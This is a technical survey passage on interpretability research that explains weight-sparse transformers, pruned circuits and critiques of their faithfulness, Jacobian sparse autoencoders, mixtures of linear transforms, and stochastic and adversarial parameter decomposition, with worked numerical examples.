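H is 1 if τ_i is positive and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. H is flat on both sides of zero, so it gives no useful gradient, and the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth sigmoid instead. A search then finds the smallest number of nodes that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

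Each mask applies at every token of every prompt, so the method produces one circuit for the whole task, unlike an attribution graph. It replaces the activation of each removed node with that node's average over the training text (mean ablation). Gao and colleagues prefer this to patching in activations from a partner prompt, because patching can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would not reveal the nodes that copy the name.

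### Closing a string

The clearest circuit completes a string such as print("Circuit sparsity, which needs a double quote at the end because it began with one. The tokenizer treats an opening bracket and the quote after it as a single token, and does the same for a quote and the closing bracket. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the research, describes the computation in plain steps, and the paper identifies the components:

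1. The embedding of the opening token marks a double quote in one residual channel and a single quote in another.
2. In the first MLP, neuron 863 detects double quotes and neuron 2790 detects single quotes.
3. The MLP's output turns these into two new signals. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it shows where a string began. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it shows the type.
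4. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is.
5. The head copies the type to the last token, where a positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value a closing single quote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 4, the opening quote's key is 2, and the 20 other tokens' keys are 0. The opening quote's attention score is 4 × 2 = 8 and each other token's is 0, so the softmax gives the opening quote 99.3% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head writes 0.99 or −0.99 at the last token.

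The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could draw all of it. They also checked some of the simplifications. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the loss by only 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero. One of the last nodes, channel 83, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, even in ordinary code outside the task. The researchers note that they picked this node as a good example and that others respond to more than one thing.

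The MLP can be traced here because the two neurons have clear meanings and fixed weights connect them to the channels before and after. The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think a person might be able to find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Several channels detect opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all earlier tokens and writes the result to a channel that represents how deeply the list is nested. A later head promotes the double bracket only if the average exceeds a threshold.

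This mechanism should fail when a list is long. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 among 10 has an average of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.15, the model gets both right. But 2 brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list led the model to close the list with two brackets, as if it were nested. Correct predictions about new inputs are much stronger evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the prompts used to find it.

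To make the description this simple, the researchers removed some components by hand, including 48 neurons in a late MLP, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They argue that the removed parts were redundant. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 edges, and the removed attention channels and neurons have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

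### Size, capability and cost

To measure the effect of sparsity, the team compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts its training text about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks. Removing the circuits' nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

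Removing weights from a finished model may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image transformers with most of their weights removed after training. The pruned versions of one model had circuits with 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than those of the dense version, but more nodes on average.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, because those weights can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. The comparison covers models with about 1 to 15 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues report that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remains difficult.

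Another obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both for training and for use. Graphics processors multiply large blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an H100, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that could handle scattered weights. Better software could recover part of the difference. But even specialised hardware would need extra space to route each weight separately, so the researchers expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

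They do not expect to train the most capable models this way. They hope, among other things, to build a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3. The circuits in these models might show researchers what to look for in larger ones.

### Bridges to a dense model

The method would be more useful if a sparse model could explain an existing dense model. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and a dense model's before every attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

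One term in the loss compares the translated activations with the real ones. For a second term, the dense model runs up to some layer, its activations are translated, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. A third term starts with the sparse model and switches to the dense one. The second and third terms both train the combined model to reproduce the dense model's predictions. Each run switches between the models only once, because training on every possible mixture of layers would take too much compute.

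The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they moved the channel for the quote type towards its value for a single quote. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line. This made the colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

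These tests show that some channels of the sparse model correspond to directions in the dense one, but not that both models compute with those directions in the same way. Like the replacement models made of transcoders, a bridged model is a substitute that may take different steps from the original model.

### Do pruned circuits match the sparse model?

Even without a bridge, a pruned circuit can differ from the model it came from. Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. This test replaces an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text, rather than only with its average, as mean ablation does. It also requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Early results showed that the first condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

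In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The models in this study learned from simple English stories instead of code, and Drori pruned them on three tasks:

- After "when", a name and an action, the model has to continue with "he" or "she".
- In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", it has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
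- At the end of a short sentence, it has to choose a full stop or a question mark.

The main finding held up on the first two tasks, where the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori then found four reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the models do.

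The pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the prompts right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so the method distinguishes the two tasks to some extent. Still, a small circuit that performs well isn't proof that the model had such a circuit before pruning.

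A second problem was that the pruned circuit left out how the original model finds the name. In the original model, a head important for pronouns attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to all tokens. It still worked because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

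Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned and original models. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. In the circuit for question marks, a node at an MLP's output detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who labels nodes by their activations in the pruned model can therefore give a convincing but false account of the original.

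The last problem was that the pruned circuits could fail on new inputs. In the prompts used to prune the model for the second task, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun that matched the first name's gender, as intended, or the one opposite to the second name's gender. These rules give different answers if both people are men, as in "when Leo was at the store, Peter urged". The original model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81% on prompts of this kind, so it couldn't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the correct pronoun a probability close to 0 when the genders matched.

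Another shortcut for a pruned circuit is to shrink the final vector, so that normalisation scales up a weak signal. Suppose the original model's final vector has an average size of 5 and a component of 2 in the direction of the correct token. After normalisation, this component is 0.4. If a pruned circuit writes a component of only 0.5 but the whole vector has shrunk to a size of 1, the normalised component is 0.5. The circuit then favours the correct token more strongly than the original model does, with a quarter of the signal. When Drori fixed the normalisation at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024.

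### What the criticism applies to

Drori presents these results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The results also don't directly test the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Using zero made the circuits smaller in nearly all comparisons. Drori later suspected that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

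The string-closing and bracket circuits have support that Drori's circuits lacked. Channel 83 keeps its meaning in ordinary code, and the bracket circuit predicted errors of the unpruned model. The criticism is more serious for the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller. That number comes from automatic pruning on all the tasks, only three of which the researchers studied by hand. A method that required circuits to be faithful might enlarge the sparse and dense models' circuits by different factors. Drori recommends repeating the comparison with such a method.

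One reader replied that they had seen similar problems in other work on pruning. A method that is allowed to remove many nodes can choose nodes whose effects cancel. For example, if one node adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though each node matters to the model. The reader suggested testing a circuit by removing random subsets of the nodes outside it, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible, with some limits on the search so that it can't exploit random noise. If the circuit is right, the behaviour should survive any of these removals.

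Drori expects attribution graphs to be less affected by this problem, because pruning them doesn't directly optimise the model's performance on a task. Drori still wants researchers to check them in the same way.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A pruned circuit also describes what a weight does in only one task, and the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. They removed only one weight at a time and left the rest of the model intact, which avoids the problem of multiple removals whose effects cancel out.

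For each weight in a sample from the MLPs, they set it to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model sees these passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule f, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE_0) / ΔCE

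inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE_0) / ΔCE

CE_0 is the loss of the intact model, and ΔCE is the increase in loss when the weight is set to zero everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and CE_¬f is the loss when it is restored only where the rule doesn't apply. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.00005, so recovery is 0.875. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.00038, so inverse is 0.05. The score is 0.875, above the required 0.75. A rule may apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything. A rule that applied to a random half of tokens would score about 0.5.

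The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the average score over ten new text samples also had to be reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

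The two models by Drori make the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the strictest score from 1.5% to 9.6%. Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss passed. The percentages differed by up to 30 points depending on which of four language models wrote the rules, but the ranking of the models being tested stayed the same.

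Individual weights can show details that a neuron's activation hides. In the model by Gao and colleagues, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights with separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech gets positive input from words like "whispered" and "shouted", while other weights keep it from responding to similar verbs like "thought" and "believed" by reducing its activation.

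Some of the failures may come from the form of the rules, which use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because the same token can open or close a string. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. Such rules can't express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person, so weights that depend on meaning may count as uninterpretable even if they have a clear purpose.

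Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight in the seventh layer of the code model that matters almost exclusively at "import" and "from". The rule doesn't show what the neuron does with this information or which later components use it, so a researcher would still have to trace the circuit to find out.

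## Can the MLP's computation be decomposed directly?

In an ordinary dense model, a single weight usually takes part in many computations, so few weights have a rule as simple as the one for "import" and "from". Discarding the small weights wouldn't separate these computations. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in a one-layer language model whose intended connections overlap in size with the accidental ones caused by superposition, and a toy model in which no size cut-off separates the two.

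Several groups have therefore looked for better units than weights or neurons. Without changing the model, they try to describe its computation so that only a few parts or connections matter on any given input.

### Features with few connections

SAEs before and after an MLP provide sparse features on both sides, but standard SAE training doesn't limit the connections between those features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik et al.) trains both SAEs together so that each feature after the MLP depends on only a few features before it.

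Both SAEs use TopK, so they need no penalty on their activations. If x is the MLP's input, y its output, and J_ij the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ / k²) Σ_ij |J_ij|

For example, suppose an MLP maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). If the features on both sides are the coordinates, all four slopes have size 1, so they add 4 to the sum. If the output features instead point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each input feature affects only one of them, with a slope of 1.41, so the slopes add only 2.83. Both choices reconstruct the output perfectly, but the last term of the loss is smaller for the second.

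The obstacle is the size of the Jacobian. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But with k = 32, only 32 features are active on each side at any token, and TopK gives all the others a slope of zero. That leaves 1,024 entries per token. For an ordinary MLP, a single formula gives them all:

J = E W_out D(x̂) W_in U

The columns of U are the directions of the active input features, the rows of E are the encoder vectors of the active output features, and D holds the slopes of the neurons' nonlinearities. Training a pair of SAEs this way on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the extra term adds little to the time needed to train two.

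In Pythia-410M, setting λ to 0.5 greatly reduced the number of large slopes, and the model's prediction loss was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. Larger values damaged the reconstruction, almost entirely on the output side. The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on models whose weights they had reset to random values. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, and the extra term also made a larger difference in those models. This suggests that the method detects something the model learned. Interpretability scores are weaker evidence, because an earlier study found that ordinary SAEs score about equally well on trained and random transformers.

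The researchers also checked whether the slopes hold for larger changes. They lowered the activation of one input feature by 1, when a typical activation was 2.5, and compared the change in an output feature with the slope. The two had nearly the same size in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. Many of these pairs presumably have slopes close to zero, for which "no change" is an easy prediction. The test also holds the token's other features fixed. An output feature that computes the product ab is linear in a, but its slope is b, which can differ on every token. So the remaining edges are not input-invariant.

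The method covers only one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues implemented it only for ungated MLPs. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a related attempt to learn sparse connections. Many of the features and connections were interpretable, but the SAEs sometimes missed the direction that mattered for the computation. The post attributes this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

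### Matrices that switch on and off

A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. If the right output varies smoothly with the input, the transcoder needs many narrow features to approximate it, like the lookup features for pairs of digits in Haiku's addition graphs. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary note that Anthropic published in 2025, replace these features with matrices:

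MOLT(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each term is called a transform. The factor φ(e_t · x − b_t) is a gate that is zero for most transforms on any given token. When the gate is nonzero, the matrix U_t V_t turns x into a contribution to the MLP's output. V_t has r rows and U_t has r columns, so U_t V_t first reduces x to r numbers, and r is called the transform's rank. As with transcoders, the transforms are trained to match the MLP's output, with a penalty that keeps most gates at zero.

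Addition shows how one transform can serve many features. Suppose a model stores each digit n as a point on a circle, at an angle of 36n degrees. A transform whose gate opens when one number ends in 6 could then rotate the other number's digit by 216 degrees. This moves 9 from 324 degrees to 540 degrees, or 180 degrees, which stands for 5. It moves 3 from 108 degrees to 324 degrees, which stands for 9. A single transform of rank 2 handles all ten digits, and ten such transforms handle every sum. A transcoder with one feature for each pair of digits would need 55 features.

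In practice, Lindsey and colleagues used much higher ranks. Their transforms had ranks of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32, with the number of transforms doubling each time the rank halved. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. Even the smallest mixtures did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. But matching the number of active units does not make the comparison fair, because a transform of rank 512 has about as many weights as 512 transcoder features.

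In the 18-layer research model, the mixtures also matched the MLP's Jacobian better than transcoders did. The transcoders' match got worse as they got larger, while the mixtures' match was more stable. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, because a single transform can respond to small changes in hundreds of directions, while a transcoder feature can respond in only one. The better match makes the mixture a more faithful substitute for the MLP, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate part for each transform.

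Transforms don't represent concepts, so a circuit still needs features before and after the MLP, for example from SAEs. Upstream feature i contributes to downstream feature j through transform t by

g_t × z_i × (e_j · U_t V_t d_i)

where g_t is the value of the gate and z_i the activation of the upstream feature. The last factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input. An attention head's contribution has the same form, with the attention weight in place of the gate. This gives the MLP the split between a fixed connection and a few variable factors that its own neurons don't allow.

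However, the researchers found the fixed factors hard to interpret, presumably because of interference. They had more success tracing single prompts and labelling each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed a recognisable operation, but others explained little. In one graph, a "Paris" feature received input from a "France" feature through a transform that also represented France. Many edges also ran through transforms that switch on at words like "is" or "Assistant".

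### Dividing up the weights

A mixture of transforms is still a separate network trained to imitate the MLP. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's own weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few parts as possible needed to process any one input.

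Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used gradients to estimate which k parts mattered most on an input, then trained those k parts to reproduce the network's output on their own. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, but each part was as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right k.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method (SPD) that splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

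W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads its input along v_c and writes along u_c. For example, one subcomponent of W_in could read the direction for "Polish surname" and write to all 100 neurons that process it. The computation would then no longer be spread over 100 nodes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Training works as follows:

1. A penalty on the squared difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents makes them add up to the original weights.
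2. For each input, small trained networks predict the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it wholly or partly.
3. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The network runs with the masked weights Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, and a second penalty measures how far its output is from the original.
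5. A third penalty, Σ_c g_c^p, pushes the importances towards zero.

If three subcomponents have importances of 1, 0.2 and 0, and all three random numbers are 0.5, the masks are 1, 0.6 and 0.5. The first subcomponent stays intact, while the other two shrink by amounts that change at each training step.

As in pruned circuits, a method can discard two parts because their effects cancel. SPD's random masks address this problem. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a logit, masks of 0.9 and 0.2 leave 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 instead of 0. The output changes, so SPD has to mark both as important.

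### A test with a known answer

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested SPD on the toy model of superposition, which stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The correct decomposition of this model is known. Each column of W holds one feature's direction, and when that feature is absent, the column is multiplied by zero and isn't needed, so there should be one subcomponent per column.

Other ways of dividing W also add up to the right matrix. Splitting it into its two rows takes only two subcomponents, but almost every input needs both. With one feature present at a time, splitting by columns uses one active subcomponent per input and splitting by rows uses about two, so the penalty on importance is lower for the columns.

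Of SPD's 20 subcomponents, five matched the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and the other 15 were close to zero. The matching ones averaged 99.3% of the columns' length, whereas APD's components had shrunk to about 90%. SPD also succeeded with 40 features in ten dimensions.

The next test inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the network. A transcoder could split such a linear map into ever narrower features. SPD again had 20 subcomponents available but used only two for this matrix, the fewest that can sum to it. APD failed on this network.

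The most relevant toy network for MLPs is the one with 50 neurons that applies ReLU to 100 sparse features. SPD divided W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, and each wrote to the same neurons that the network uses for that feature. It also worked when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although those results depended on the random starting weights. Splitting W_in by feature is what one would want from a method when features share neurons, although later work showed that this network doesn't really compute more features than it has neurons.

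The result for W_out was less clear. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together and so acted as one block, whereas APD had found about one part per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen, but they hadn't known the right answer beforehand. When they set the penalty on importance too high, SPD also split W_out into roughly one part per feature. So SPD doesn't require choosing k, but its result still depends on how heavily training penalises importance.

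### Scaling up to a language model

The largest language model decomposed this way has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with 3,072 GeLU neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained it on general text for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever noticeably used, and processing a token required 205 on average.

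Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), makes two main changes to SPD. First, besides random masks, it uses masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, though these can still shrink only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. The researchers justify this strict test with an extreme example. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, then add one leftover part to make the sum correct. Each text would need only one part, but the parts would be a lookup table with no relation to the model. This decomposition fails as soon as the supposedly unneeded parts are partly switched on.

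Second, VPD penalises subcomponents that are needed often. Without this penalty, a single subcomponent could combine two unrelated computations, one for positive readings and one for negative ones. If a subcomponent is fully important on n tokens in a batch, the new penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). For 200 tokens, this is 1,530. For two subcomponents that are each fully important on 100 of those tokens, the total is 1,332, so training favours putting the two computations in separate subcomponents.

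The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents running. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents running | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

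So the 205 subcomponents per token lose much of what the model learned. The adversarial test, which uses gradient ascent to find the worst masks, is harder still. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random interference that rarely matters. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect better methods to achieve considerably more.

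This affects whether explanations of single prompts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents suffices for one prompt and another set for a second prompt, the two sets together should work on both, because the subcomponents added to each set are unimportant on that set's prompt. If adding them can harm the output, however, the combination may fail.

At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than replacing all four MLPs with transcoders did, under three ways of counting active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained layer by layer. VPD's advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objectives, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

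The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. VPD always used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (counted slightly differently from above) as the number available varied from half to four times the original, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. A stable number suggests that the model determines how many parts there are, but it doesn't prove that each part is a real mechanism.

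Shi and colleagues estimate that the model is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published SAEs and transcoders. Training is also computationally demanding because the search for damaging masks requires repeated passes through the whole model.

### Pronouns, brackets and emoticons

To trace circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated attributions between subcomponents. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents and two main paths:

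- At "princess", a subcomponent of the first MLP's input matrix leads to one in its output matrix that is active on female names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts. The last attention layer carries this information to "lost", where it promotes "her". When the researchers removed the attention subcomponent that writes it, the model predicted "his".
- At "lost", a subcomponent in the third MLP's input matrix detects verbs. It feeds one in the output matrix that promotes object pronouns. The detector takes context into account. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important at the first "like" but not at the second.

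When the researchers pruned the graph without adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, along the same two paths. On their own, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But with adversarial masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the answer, but many of the others also affect it, for example by suppressing alternatives. Even the 150 leave out some subcomponents that affect the answer, since adversarial masks lowered the probability to 0.443. The researchers did not try to interpret the whole graph.

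The MLPs also help the model close brackets. After an open angle bracket and two variables, the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. This fell to 0.158 after removing one subcomponent from the last MLP's output matrix, to 0.243 after removing only one from the MLP before it, and to 0.046 after removing both. With both removed, the model favoured other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so these subcomponents seem to determine the type of bracket rather than whether to close one.

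In a third case, the researchers edited part of an MLP by hand. Six subcomponents in the third MLP's output matrix are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on the same characters elsewhere. The researchers changed one subcomponent's writing vector to point towards the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is direct evidence that the subcomponent helps complete emoticons, as its activations suggest.

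The manual edit was less impressive when compared with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to the weights. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. Trained on ten, it had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more across general text. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they picked this case because the model happened to have subcomponents specifically for emoticons.

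### The nonlinearity between the parts

Dividing up W_in and W_out doesn't remove the nonlinearity between them. In the two-neuron example, C = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(a − b), an exact decomposition of W_in has one subcomponent for A, which writes (1, 1) to the two neurons, and one for B, which writes (1, −1). A single subcomponent of W_out reads the neurons with the weights (2, −1). All three subcomponents are the same on every input, but the slope from A's subcomponent to the output still varies between inputs, as before.

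From one MLP's output to a later MLP's input, the direct connection between subcomponents is a fixed dot product, apart from normalisation. Inside an MLP, the attribution from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

(∂a_c / ∂a_c′) × a_c′ × g_c′

where a is what a subcomponent reads from its input, and the derivative leaves out paths through other subcomponents. This is a local slope on one prompt, like the edges in earlier circuits of neurons and SAE features.

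Bushnaq and colleagues accept that such graphs show how strongly the parts influence one another, but not what function connects them. In a preliminary analysis, MLP subcomponents tended to interact in simpler ways than they could have. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training, because it would be hard to remove many subcomponents freely if many of them interacted. They call the result encouraging but far from definitive.
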